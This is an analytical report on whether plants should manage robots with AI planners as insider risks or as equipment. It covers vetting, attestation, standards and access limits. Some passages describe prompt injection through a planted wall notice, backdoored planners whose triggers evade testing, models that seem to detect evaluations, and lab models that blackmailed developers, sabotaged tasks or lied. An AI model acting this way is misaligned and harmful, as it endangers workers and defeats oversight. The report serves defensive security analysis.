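Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supports the insider comparison for a different reason. Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, writes that engineers could trace the behaviour of traditional software to particular code but cannot do so with today's models, even though companies let these models take critical actions. He would treat models as insider risks without assuming they are malicious, because "any sufficiently capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes" or fall under someone else's control. Because it covers outside control, his argument is more relevant to a subverted robot than the memo by Pistillo and colleagues, who worry mainly about models with the wrong goals.

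Nadella's remedies start with ordinary office security. At a bank's event in Sydney in November 2026, he said that every agent and model needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee does (Neely, 2026, *Treat your AI models as insider risk*). In his essay, he insists that the controls must sit outside the model, and he cites a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. He accepts that models can usefully check one another, but warns that a company may end up with one opaque model watching another. He says that no single model should control both a system's behaviour and the evidence needed to check it.

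A vendor's cloud service would break the same rule if it controlled both the robot's door permissions and its movement logs. The plant could do better by running the door system itself and keeping the logs from its own card readers.

Nadella uses the word "insider" for a rather different project from Martin and Mercer's. For Martin and Mercer, personnel security builds trust by ensuring that the people or systems with access deserve it and continue to, which leads towards better background checks. Nadella wants companies to assume from the start that a model is compromised, and he concludes that the most trustworthy system will be the one that requires them to trust the model least. His approach leads towards stronger containment, which an engineer who has never heard of insider risk might also build around an unreliable pump. His support for the label is therefore weak support for borrowing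 personnel methods. Microsoft also sells software for managing identities and permissions, which gives him a commercial interest in the comparison.

Microsoft has separately drafted a code of conduct for its own models that resembles a staff handbook. According to IT-Online's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026), the draft, published on 14 September, takes priority over users' preferences and requires models to resist attempts by web pages or other outside content to change its core rules. Models may not expand their own goals, and any AI they delegate work to must accept limits at least as strict. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that models must never resist correction or shutdown. Microsoft invited public comment for six weeks and plans to use the revised code to guide model development from 2027.

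If the inspection robot's planner reliably followed such a code, it should not obey a malicious notice on the solvent-store wall, because a notice has no authority to give orders. The code would not help against an outsider who called the robot's skills directly or replaced the planner with a backdoored one, since the model that had learned the rules would no longer be in control. The draft also describes Microsoft's AI as "not conscious" and rejects legal personhood for it, so a company can evidently manage AI as an insider without regarding it as a person.

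### The Shanghai "kidnapping" and other evidence

Few real cases support the insider view, and its best-known robot case is a poor one. Martin and Mercer first set out their argument in January 2025 in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. They said that few real-life examples had come to light, and cited a robot "kidnapping" 12 other robots as an exception. They repeated the claim that April in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), an early version of their journal article. In the journal article, they say more cautiously that the robot encouraged others to leave their stations, although a later passage still refers to it abducting them.

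Footage from August 2024 shows a small robot called Erbai in a Shanghai showroom with twelve larger robots. It asks them whether they are working overtime, invites them home and leads them all out. Both manufacturers reportedly described this as part of a controlled experiment they had approved beforehand (Samson, 2024, *Tiny robot 'kidnaps' a dozen larger robots in Shanghai*). The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald reports that Erbai's maker had ordered it to persuade the others, and that the company with the showroom robots acknowledged that Erbai had gained access to the robots' internal operating protocol. According to the Kashmir Monitor, a spokesperson for Erbai's maker said the robot exploited a security loophole.

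These news reports are brief and partly second-hand, and they leave the technical details unclear. They suggest that the friendly conversation may have mattered much less than the access to the other robots' controls. Martin and Mercer use the episode to suggest that language models share some human weaknesses, but it looks more like a staged demonstration of subversion, in which an outside machine steered the twelve robots away from the showroom where they belonged. If a loophole made that possible, the remedy was to fix the software.

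Martin and Mercer's other examples are all experiments. A language model in a simulated trading firm acted on an insider tip and hid its reason from its manager, and models playing blackjack departed from the expected behaviour. In the example most relevant to a plant, researchers trained models to act maliciously in secret and found that later safety training did not remove the behaviour, which is much like a backdoor. Martin and Mercer acknowledge that such cases do not require human-like deceit. They say real cases are scarce because nobody is looking for them, which may be true, but the size of the risk remains unknown.

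A more serious weakness is the limited evidence on managing people. Martin and Mercer call personnel security "an immature and somewhat neglected discipline" compared with cyber security, and say there is limited evidence that many of its methods work. Practitioners still struggle to find signs that reliably predict who will become a threat. Managing robots as insiders appeals partly because organisations have decades of experience with staff, but long use of a measure does not show that it works. This problem is most serious for measures that depend on judging character. Locks are less affected because they stop any person or robot without a key, and no one has to predict who will become a threat.

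### An insider without a motive

Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. They support this with laboratory tests in which models blackmailed their developers, sabotaged tasks or lied about their actions, but caution that models may not behave this way in real use. The models in those tests acted against their organisation's wishes without an outsider controlling them, so the tests provide little evidence about the inspection robot, which in this scenario has no aims of its own and follows an intruder's commands.

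Calling a hijacked robot an insider threat describes the harm correctly but not the cause. If a bribed technician or a hijacked robot opens a valve that should be shut, the same solvent escapes, and the same restriction on access could prevent both. However, a manager may notice an employee's growing resentment and intervene, whereas nothing the robot does will warn that somebody is about to steal the vendor's password. The robot's behavior can change between one command and the next, then return to normal when the intruder disconnects. A single shared key may also give an intruder control of a whole fleet, while bribing one technician does not corrupt the rest of the shift.

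Some differences between robots and employees help the operator. A plant can run the same test on a robot a thousand times, erase its software or leave it switched off for a week, none of which it could do to an employee. The plant can include the robot in its insider programme to limit the robot's access and make a manager responsible for it, and leave out the checks for debts and grievances.

Those parts remain useful for the people around the robot. An outsider might pay a technician to leave its Bluetooth on, or blackmail one of the vendor's engineers into sharing a login. The technician and the engineer are both human insiders, and through the robot they could reach valves that they can't get near with their own passes.

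## The case for managing robots as equipment

Engineers who regard a robot as equipment would count the bribed technician and the blackmailed vendor engineer as insider threats, but not the robot. In their view, the adversary is the outsider who broke in, and the robot is a machine he has compromised. They think a plant should treat it like a hacked pump controller, by fixing the flaw, checking who can send commands and limiting the damage an attacker could do with it. They also think talk of trust and betrayal only distracts people from that work.

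### A machine like any other

The German inspection and testing company TÜV Rheinland says in *Industrial Robotics and Cybersecurity* (2025) that many people get "seduced by the anthropomorphic nature" of some robots and overthink the security risk. It wants companies to assess a robot as a combination of mechanical parts, sensors, actuators and software "like any other machinery".

The flaws researchers have found so far support this view. Unitree's shared keys and the Vision 60's unprotected administration page were ordinary software mistakes. Checking whether two G1 robots held the same key would have revealed more than a long assessment of whether one was trustworthy.

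*Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues, 2018) takes a similar position. It describes a robot as a "network of computers" and proposes assessing its physical, network, firmware and application layers in turn. An assessor might look for open ports behind unlocked panels, for example, or check whether anyone would notice that someone had opened the casing. The paper also calls for the network inside the robot to be as secure as its links to the outside. The insider view compares a robot to an employee, who has one level of clearance, but an inspection robot's camera, arm and radio may come from three suppliers and deserve different amounts of confidence.

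Industrial-control specialists say much the same about AI in general. In *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Labs quotes Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation, which makes control systems, as saying that AI "doesn't fundamentally change how cybersecurity should be managed" in a plant. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, says a company that follows the IEC 62443 security standards should have little risk from AI embedded in its control systems. Neither was discussing robots that walk around. Rockwell and TÜV Rheinland sell services based on this approach, so they have a commercial interest in it.

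Underhill applies the idea to humanoids, telling security teams to start by classifying them as operational technology (OT), the programmable systems that act on the physical world, such as the computers that run a reactor. His reason is that many office security tools are designed for devices that can tolerate scans, patches and delays, which could be dangerous for a machine in motion.

### Protecting the chemical plant

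An operator who takes this view would begin with an inventory. Lauren Blocker, also of Rockwell, told Labs that the plant needs to know the firmware version, software, user accounts, privileges and settings of every machine, not just its network address. The inspection robot's entry should include its Bluetooth radio and any mobile connection the vendor uses for servicing. TÜV Rheinland warns that such connections sometimes exist without the operator's knowledge.

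The plant would then insist on signed updates. The vendor uses a secret key to compute a signature for each update, and the robot installs the update only if the signature is valid. As long as the key stays secret, this stops an outsider from altering the software on its way to the plant, but it does not stop an intruder from changing the software before the vendor signs it. According to Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026), attackers are likely to target the credentials, cloud services and update channels that control such machines. Underhill therefore also recommends staged rollouts and a way to return to the previous version. A plant with four robots could update one and watch it for a week before updating the rest.

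Authenticated commands are the next protection. The robot, or a server in front of it, checks who sent each command and whether that sender may give it. Such a check would have kept strangers out of the Vision 60's administration page. The check works only if people keep their passwords secret, and TÜV Rheinland describes factories where staff stick a note with the username and password on the robot.

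Network segmentation limits what an intruder can reach after getting in, because the plant blocks every connection between zones unless it has explicitly approved that connection. The inspection robot might send pictures to one server and receive its schedule from another, but have no route to the computers that run the reactors.

If all of this fails, the safety controller should still limit physical harm. ISO 10218-1, the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for industrial robots (ISO, 2025), covers speed monitoring, limits on stopping time and distance, and mechanical or software limits on movement. Mechanical limits protect better against a remote attacker, who cannot move a steel stop over a network. TÜV Rheinland points out that someone could tamper with a safety zone that exists only in software.

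These protections also reduce the time robots can work. TÜV Rheinland notes that shutting down a robot for a security patch takes planning because companies want their industrial robots in constant use. An operator may therefore keep running software with a known flaw until the next maintenance period.

### Safety engineering and security

Supporters of the equipment view rely on both safety engineering and security, which deal with different causes of harm. TÜV Rheinland defines functional safety as defence against random and systematic technical failure, and cybersecurity as defence against negligent and wilful actions. A worn sensor is a safety problem, while an intruder who falsifies the sensor's reading is a security problem, even if both could cause the same injury.

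The calculations that engineers use for safety show why this difference matters. In Analog Devices' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an engineer who sat on the ISO committee explains that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 dropped a default requirement for redundant safety circuits. After years of debate, the committee settled on a rate of dangerous failures instead:

4.43 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour = about one failure in 2.26 million hours, or 258 years of continuous running

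The 258-year figure is reassuring if parts fail at random, but it no longer applies if an attacker can change the safety controller's settings and choose when it fails. A second circuit may not help. Two circuits rarely wear out in the same hour, but one malicious update could disable both, a common-cause failure.

Standards writers have disagreed about how far to combine safety and cybersecurity. According to the Analog Devices engineer, whether a safety standard should mention cybersecurity at all is always controversial. Under IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), designers should analyse security threats if the hazard analysis finds that malevolent or unauthorised action is reasonably foreseeable. Now that researchers have taken over several commercial robots, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that such action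 was unforeseeable.

### Standards and laws in December 2026

IEC 62443 is the main set of security standards for industrial control systems, and TÜV Rheinland says it applies equally well to robots. Its seven basic requirements are that a system identify its users, enforce their permissions, protect its software from unauthorised changes, keep data confidential, restrict data flows between zones, respond to incidents in time, and keep essential services running.

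An assessor can then give the system a security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations, level 2 against intentional attacks by simple means, level 3 against attacks by sophisticated means, and level 4 against sophisticated attackers with extended resources, such as a state. These levels classify attackers by what they can do, so an assessor does not need to know their motives, whereas the IAEA classifies insiders by intent and willingness to act. TÜV Rheinland says level 4 requires a large investment that may be disproportionate in most industrial settings. A nuclear fuel plant could well be an exception.

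ISO published the current edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025. It is not a general security standard, because it covers cybersecurity only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". According to an Analog Devices engineer, it requires a cybersecurity risk assessment and refers readers to IEC 62443 only through another document. The engineer would have liked more emphasis on IEC 62443. The United States has adopted the standard as R15.06-2025, and ANSI, the American standards institute, lists an additional part on the use of robot cells. ISO's guide to using the second part of ISO 10218 is still a committee draft, approved for the next stage (ISO, 2026).

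ISO 10218 has large gaps for the robots discussed here. Its second part, which covers complete installations, excludes hazards related to nuclear environments, potentially explosive environments and the mobility of robots on mobile platforms (ISO, 2025). Compliance would therefore give little assurance about a humanoid at a nuclear site like Melox or a robot that walks through a solvent store.

Existing standards did not address the hazards of robots that have to balance, so ISO is developing ISO 25785-1, which will cover two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled robots in industry. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation, with a second part on installation to follow separately. According to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, a post by a supplier in the working group, development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which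 would mean publication around mid-2028. The draft excludes hazards in nuclear and potentially explosive environments, so the gaps there would remain.

China, where Unitree is based, is planning its own rules. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed setting at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that on 2 December the ministry opened consultation on plans for several mandatory standards, including ones for the electrical and mechanical safety of humanoids. A related ethics standard would require every robot to have a unique code that nobody can alter. The code would make it easier to keep an inventory of robots, but a manufacturer could still give every robot the same secret key.

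Two EU laws put more of the responsibility on manufacturers. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and has stricter requirements for safety, cybersecurity and AI functions, according to *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, a webinar notice from the Swedish research institute RISE. *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, an article in the Spanish trade publication Interempresas, explains that machines reaching the market from that date must identify the software they need to operate safely and keep evidence of every intervention in it, including authorised ones. Recording authorised interventions is useful because an intruder with a vendor engineer's stolen password would appear to be authorised.

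The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected hardware and software, separately sold components and some remote data processing (Budapest Business Journal, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), so it may apply to a robot vendor's cloud service as well as to the robot. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026; Stanislavova, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). These reports may eventually give a better idea of how often criminals attack robots. From December 2027, cybersecurity will be a condition for selling digital products in Europe (Stanislavova, 2026).

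A plant that buys a robot in December 2026 is too early for most of this. Underhill advises putting similar terms in the contract by requiring full documentation of the robot's ports, detailed logs of its commands and a way to reverse updates. He also recommends two publications from NIST, the US standards agency. Its guide to OT security covers the robot as a physical system, and its framework for managing AI risk is meant to help an organisation decide who oversees the planner and how to measure its risks.

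### An attacker who stays within the limits

Designers commonly set safety limits to guard against faults and mistakes. The second part of ISO 10218 covers hazards from intended use and from misuse "reasonably foreseeable by the integrator", the company that installs the robot. The draft for balancing robots has a similar test for the manufacturer. Foreseeable misuse includes, for example, a worker leaning on the robot's arm. An intelligent attacker, however, can study the limits and look for harmful actions they allow.

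Some of those actions involve very little movement. TÜV Rheinland gives the example of an arm that turns 30 degrees when it should turn 27. In some jobs the error would not matter, but in others it could ruin the product or injure someone nearby. Both angles could easily be within the arm's permitted range. Even a robot standing still could do harm by blocking an emergency exit during a solvent leak, and it would satisfy every limit on speed and force.

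Engineers have a good answer to part of this problem. If opening a valve is dangerous because of the solvent behind it, the plant can fit a mechanical interlock that holds the valve shut while the pipe is under pressure. The interlock would stop a hijacked robot, a bribed technician and a careless one equally well.

But someone has to think of each dangerous combination in advance and fit an interlock for it. Many manual valves in plants have no interlock because the plants rely on trained staff to know when to leave them alone. A robot that can reach the same valves may not have that judgement, and an outsider who controls the robot has no reason to exercise it.

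Patching offers less protection when someone misleads the planner with input that looks valid. Suppose a visitor tapes a notice to the wall of the solvent store saying that valve three must stay open for maintenance. The robot is running genuine, signed software, and the supervisor who ordered the inspection is who she claims to be. The planner has permission to operate the valve, and the arm moves slowly and gently, so the robot passes every check even though it opens the wrong valve.

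In this case, the vendor may have no faulty line of code to correct. It could retrain the model to ignore such notices, and the retrained model might do so far more reliably. But the vendor could not confirm this fix the way an engineer can confirm that a page now requires a password, because a planner that ignores a thousand test notices may still act on the next one.

Segmentation does not solve this problem either. Reynolds told Labs that if a plant does not allow embedded AI to communicate outside its zone, the network will block it from doing so. That is a sound way to stop an AI system from sending recipes to a server abroad, but the notice on the wall reaches the robot through its camera and never passes through a firewall.

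A better defence within the equipment view is to give the planner less power. Mike Carr of the security company Xona Systems recommends isolating AI tools from direct access to production equipment and requiring human approval of any changes they recommend for critical infrastructure. In the solvent store, the planner could propose opening the valve and a technician would decide. This would protect against the notice if the technician checked properly, but a robot that needs a technician's permission for every valve saves much less labour.

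Martin and Mercer consider cyber security necessary but not sufficient. They write in their preprint that access controls are "never watertight" and that a determined insider can usually get round them.

This is a fair criticism of a plant that only installs patches and firewalls, but it is less persuasive against one that also fits interlocks and limits the planner. Engineers also monitor for misuse of valid access. Blocker recommends looking for unexpected changes to settings and privileges even when they come from an authenticated account, which is close to what Martin and Mercer call an in-trust measure. Personnel methods also can't necessarily fill a gap in cyber security. For example, a thorough background check on the robot's manufacturer would not have stopped the visitor with the notice.

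### What each view predicts

A plant could adopt much of both approaches, since supporters of each would restrict the robot's access and record what it does. They disagree more about which measures would work against a subverted robot. Their arguments lead to the predictions below, which can be tested against evidence about each measure.

| Measure | If the robot is best managed as an insider | If the robot is best managed as equipment |
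|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Checks on the supplier, training data and past behaviour identify many risky robots before they enter. | Those checks miss most takeovers; verifying the installed software and testing each new version catches more. |
| Privilege | Access grows as staff grant exceptions, so a manager must keep reviewing it. | Narrow permissions hold if a system outside the robot enforces them. |
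| Pairing | A second person or robot notices a wrong action and challenges it. | A second robot from the same fleet shares the weakness; an interlock is more reliable. |
| Zoning | Entry rules written for staff also work for robots, with small changes. | Staff rules miss the robot's radio links, so network barriers matter as much as doors. |
| Monitoring | Odd behaviour gives a warning before serious harm. | Changes in software, settings and commands reveal a takeover earlier than behaviour does. |
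| Response | Suspending access, investigating and holding someone responsible limits the harm and deters others. | Isolating the robot, restoring clean software and fixing the whole fleet matters more. |

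## Whether a robot can be vetted before it is admitted

High-security sites vet people before giving them access. Whether a site should treat a robot as an insider depends partly on whether similar checks would catch a dangerous robot. Some checks on people have a good equivalent for machines, but others have none.

### How nuclear plants vet people

The IAEA recommends three checks on anyone applying for work that requires access to a nuclear facility. The employer verifies the applicant's personal details, confirms their history with former employers and colleges, and assesses their integrity, honesty and reliability. This last check, the trustworthiness assessment, can draw on criminal, financial and medical records, social networks and remarks from colleagues, though national laws may restrict it. People who have not been assessed, such as temporary repair staff, should enter the most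 sensitive areas only with an escort who knows what they are allowed to do there.

The United States requires such checks. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, a plant must have "high assurance" that anyone with unescorted access is trustworthy and reliable. It verifies the applicant's identity, asks about the past three years of employment, and reviews credit history and the entire criminal record. It also contacts references, who cannot be close family or anyone who shares the applicant's home. Every applicant takes a standard psychological test, and a psychologist or psychiatrist interviews those whose scores raise concerns and everyone applying for a critical job. The plant's reviewing official may not grant access until the plant has all of this information.

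The plant then repeats many of the checks. It updates criminal and credit histories at least every five years, or every three for people such as reactor operators, security managers and network administrators. People in those jobs also repeat the psychological assessment at least every five years. Supervisors review everyone annually, and a manager must re-approve the list of people allowed into each vital area at least every 31 days.

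The US rules also cover anyone whose duties let them take electronic actions, on site or remotely, that could harm the plant's safety or security. A robot is not an "individual" under these rules, but they might well cover a vendor's engineer who could remotely steer it towards safety equipment. A US nuclear plant that admits a robot may therefore have to vet some of the people who can command it.

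### What vetting catches

The best-known British evidence is the Insider Data Collection Study by the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), the government body that Martin used to head. CPNI published it in 2009 and updated it with new cases in 2013. According to CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk*, the researchers analysed insider acts from the UK and overseas to understand how and why they happened and what could have prevented them.

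*An inspection of Border Force insider threat* (Neal, 2023) describes the three types of insider that CPNI's successor distinguishes. A deliberate insider takes the job to abuse it. A self-initiated insider decides to abuse it later, without outside help. An outsider recruits or exploits the third type after they have joined. Only 6% of the incidents in the 2013 study were deliberate infiltrations, according to *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, a British police science magazine's article about Martin's work. Most harmful insiders seem to have turned after joining, when the checks on applicants were over.

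Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) reports that outsiders recruited or induced 157 malicious insiders, or 14.0% of an American collection of about 1,100. These insiders are the closest human equivalent of a subverted robot, because someone else directs what they do. Only 51 insiders in the whole collection, or 4.6%, showed signs of disgruntlement, although case records may leave such signs out.

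The 6% figure does not show that checks on applicants are useless. Many employers in the CPNI study presumably screened applicants, so the figure may be low partly because screening kept infiltrators out. Infiltrators may also be better than other insiders at avoiding detection, and the study covers only known cases.

Border Force, which guards the UK's ports and airports, added checks on applicants in September 2020. By 19 January 2023, 581 people had failed them and been refused jobs. Neal, then the independent inspector of the UK's borders, wrote that these people could have posed a significant risk if hired. Nobody knows how many would have done any harm, since they were never hired.

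The reason for credit checks is clearer. In the CPNI cases that did significant damage, financial gain was the main motive in 47% and ideology in 20%. If a plant has a robot, credit checks are worth running on the engineer who holds the robot's passwords.

### Applying the checks to a robot

Most human checks have a rough equivalent for the chemical plant's inspection robot.

| Check on a person | Nearest check on a robot | What it can miss |
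|---|---|---|
| Identity | Attestation of its hardware and software | Malicious software that the vendor has approved |
| Work history and references | Records of its components, suppliers, model training and past flaws | Flaws that nobody has looked for, and false records |
| Credit and criminal record | None for the robot; checks on people who can command or update it | An outsider using a vetted engineer's stolen password |
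| Character and psychological assessment | Adversarial testing | Behaviour that appears only with a secret trigger |
| Reassessment every few years | Retesting after every update | Changes between tests, including changes on the vendor's servers |

Attestation is the closest match to a human check. A chip inside the robot holds a secret key that never leaves it. As the robot starts up, it computes a hash of each piece of software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The plant sends the robot a random number, and the chip replies with:

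signature of (random number + hashes), made with the robot's secret key

The plant checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved versions. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an earlier valid answer.

Attestation at start-up would detect firmware that someone had altered while the robot was in a warehouse, provided the start-up process itself was sound. It would not work if every robot held the same key, as with the Unitree keys described earlier, because any robot could then impersonate any other. It also does little to detect an intruder who gains root an hour later and changes only what is in memory.

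The plant also has to decide which software to attest. In the backdoor attack by Al Nahian and colleagues, the attacker corrupted only the soft prompt, so attesting the language model alone would not have detected the change. If the planner runs on a server, the server needs attesting as well.

A robot's work history would include a list of its software components, who trained its model and on what data, who has owned or borrowed the robot, and how quickly the vendor has fixed past flaws. Most of this comes from the vendor, so the buyer needs a second source. When a worker's former employer does not respond within three business days, the US rules require the plant to record that and confirm the employment through another source. A robot's buyer could consult independent researchers and public lists of flaws, though these are little help with an obscure model.

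Two other parts of the eCFR rules would transfer well to robots. If a contractor does some of a plant's vetting, the contract must let the plant audit the contractor and its subcontractors, even without notice. A robot buyer could ask for the same right, though a plant buying four robots may lack the bargaining power to get it. The rules also stop a plant from admitting someone another plant has refused, unless that person goes through the full initial process. Operators could tell one another which firmware versions they have rejected and why.

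Martin and Mercer assess character with a model that judges people by their benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. They think every criterion except benign intentions translates reasonably well to AI. A plant can test competence and consistency by giving the robot the same job many times. In adversarial testing, testers go further and try to make the robot misbehave. They might put false notices on the walls, try to jailbreak the planner, or send commands from an unauthorised computer.

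These tests measure how the robot responds to attacks the testers thought of, and they can reveal serious weaknesses. But consistent behavior is a less useful sign of trustworthiness in a robot than in an employee, because an outsider can take over a robot that has behaved perfectly until then.

### Why passing a test proves so little

Ordinary statistics limit what even an honest test can establish. Suppose testers show the planner 1,000 randomly chosen malicious notices and it ignores them all. A standard approximation then puts the highest failure rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, at:

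3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%

At that rate, an attacker who tried 300 different notices would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Instead of choosing notices at random, attackers can buy the same robot, search for a notice that works and bring only that one to the plant.

A backdoor is worse, because whoever builds it can make it respond only to something the testers are unlikely to try. The backdoored planners that Al Nahian and colleagues built would have passed almost any test that didn't include a trigger.

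If the trigger is a single common word, testers could in principle run a simulated task with each of 50,000 words and look for a strange plan. But an attacker who expected that could use a pair of words instead. Those 50,000 words form 2.5 billion ordered pairs, which would take about 79 years to test at one pair per second. Testers can run many simulations at once, but an attacker can lengthen the trigger more easily than testers can add computers.

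Some AI models also behave as if they can tell a test from real work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, according to the company's system card (its report on the model's tests), which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). Astra is a general-purpose model and no outsider was controlling it, so this does not establish that a robot's planner would do the same. But a planner that behaves well in an obvious test area may behave differently elsewhere, so a plant has reason to test the robot on its usual route with genuine-looking work orders.

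Software updates create a different difficulty, because they may change the robot after it has passed the test. If the vendor updates the software monthly, the robot will run about 60 versions in the five years between an ordinary US nuclear worker's criminal-record checks. If the planner runs in the vendor's cloud, the vendor can change it overnight without the plant installing anything.

The plant could require the vendor to keep the planner fixed until the plant has tested its replacement. That makes test results more meaningful but delays security fixes. If a vendor patches a Bluetooth flaw and the plant spends three weeks retesting, anyone who has read about the flaw has that long to exploit it. A sensible compromise is to install urgent fixes after a short automated test and keep the robot away from hazardous areas until it has passed the full test.

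### Phishing tests and training

Employers test people in a similar way. They send staff fake phishing emails, which imitate criminals' attempts to steal passwords or install malicious software, and record who clicks. Many then show training material to those who click, which is called embedded training.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) found that phishing training helps very little. The researchers analysed ten fake phishing emails sent over eight months in 2023 to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. The organisation randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page if they clicked. Embedded training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. The researchers also found no significant relationship between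 how recently employees had completed their annual security course and whether they clicked.

One reason is that few people read the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed fewer than a quarter. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may already have been more careful.

The wording of the email mattered far more than the training. Some emails fooled 1–2% of recipients and others more than 30%, so a result of 2% might mean that the staff were alert or that the email was unconvincing. Likewise, a planner that ignores every notice in a test may be hard to fool, or the notices may be unconvincing, so testers should also try them on a planner known to be weak.

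Passing one phishing test also did little to predict who would pass the next. In a typical month about 10% of employees failed, but more than 56% clicked at least once during the study. If 10% failed at random each month, the share failing at least once in eight months would be:

1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%

The calculation is rough because the emails varied so much, but it suggests that the employees who failed were not mainly a small careless group that an employer could have screened out.

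*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that embedded training could make people more likely to fall for phishing. One possible reason is that training can cause misunderstandings and overconfidence, as *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) observed.

Robots are easier to retrain than people. A vendor can retrain a planner on every attack that fooled it, check that the change worked and send the improved version to the whole fleet, but nobody can make a nurse read a web page carefully. The poor results of employee training in the San Diego trial therefore don't show that retraining robots is equally ineffective. However, a notice that still fools the improved planner may fool every robot in the fleet, whereas even the most effective emails in the trial fooled only a minority of employees.

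People can also warn one another. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports allowed the company to detect new phishing campaigns quickly, with an acceptable amount of extra work. But in MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, no more than 39% of employees reported the recruitment messages researchers sent them, which were based on ones foreign adversaries had used. A vendor could design a planner to report every instruction it classifies as suspicious, which would be useful as long as the attacker had not taken over the planner.

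### Excluding robots by maker or country

A third view is that, since no test can rule out a hidden backdoor, a sensitive site should refuse some robots outright based on who made them or where they were made. Supporters worry that the maker, or a government with power over it, might be the outsider.

Vetting works least well against a hostile maker. The maker writes the software, holds the key that signs updates and supplies most of the documents a buyer would check. Attestation would confirm only that the robot was running the software the maker intended. The maker could also supply a harmless robot, wait for it to pass every test and send a malicious update a year later.

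For Chinese robots, supporters can also cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work. A company that doesn't want to harm its customers might still be unable to refuse an order. The G1's regular reports to servers in China, described earlier, show that a link to the maker already exists, but they are not evidence of such an order.

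Under US nuclear rules, a plant has sufficient cause to deny access to an applicant who refuses to provide the required personal history, and does not need to show that the applicant is a saboteur. By the same reasoning, a robot maker that cannot or will not let the plant examine its software fails to qualify. The plant loses little by turning that maker down if another supplier sells a similar robot.

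US law already restricts other equipment in this way. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 bars federal agencies from buying certain telecommunications and video equipment from Huawei, Hikvision and other Chinese companies, and limits contracts with firms that use it. The American Security Drone Act of 2023 restricts federal purchases of drones from Chinese and some other foreign companies. Members of Congress have proposed similar restrictions on humanoids and other ground robots. Laws on federal purchasing do not generally stop a private chemical plant from buying a Chinese robot, so the plant's operator would have to decide whether to allow one.

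The main objection is that a robot's origin does not predict whether it has flaws or how quickly the maker will fix them. The Vision 60, whose flaws had no reported fix in July 2026, is made by a Philadelphia company, and the insecure cloud service for Shark vacuums also belonged to an American company. Unitree, by contrast, has become more responsive to researchers. These cases show that an operator who bought only American robots would still need every other check, though they are too few to show which country makes safer robots.

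A robot's origin can also be hard to establish. Orano and Capgemini presented Hoxo as their own project, but its body was reportedly designed in China. A ban on Chinese brands might not cover Hoxo, and extending it to Chinese parts might exclude many robots assembled elsewhere.

This objection is strong if the plant is worried about criminals who exploit careless programming, but weaker if it is worried about a government. A maker that promptly fixes flaws exploited by outsiders may still have to obey its own government's orders. A furniture warehouse has little reason to fear that, and would do better to choose a robot by its keys, its updates and its maker's record of fixing flaws. A nuclear fuel plant may reasonably refuse a maker that a hostile state could compel, since most of the plant's other checks depend on information from the maker.

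## Whether a robot's access can be limited to its task

A plant that cannot rule out a hidden backdoor or a stolen vendor password can still limit what an intruder would gain by taking over its robot. Employers are uneven in applying least privilege, which means giving staff only the access their work requires, partly because people find it tiresome to request each permission. Repeated requests don't tire a robot, so a plant could restrict it much more tightly than any employee.

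### Dividing up areas, duties, time and information

The IAEA treats least privilege as part of a broader approach. It advises operators to divide areas, duties, time and information into compartments so that no single insider is likely to have enough access, authority or knowledge to complete a malicious act.

Suppose that to release solvent at the chemical plant, someone must know which tank is full, enter the solvent store, and open a drain valve while nobody else is there. A technician who can do all of this needs no help. The plant could show the tank levels only in the control room, let only some technicians into the store, have others drain the tanks, and cancel everyone's pass at the end of their shift. A saboteur would then have to go beyond their normal duties, which takes more effort and which colleagues might notice.

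An inspection robot can combine access that a plant divides among its staff, even if nobody decided that it should. Its round may cross areas assigned to different technicians, it works every shift, and its memory holds pictures of everything along the way. The plant could split the round between two robots with separate maps and passes. But if both belonged to the same fleet, an intruder with a key they shared could combine their access again.

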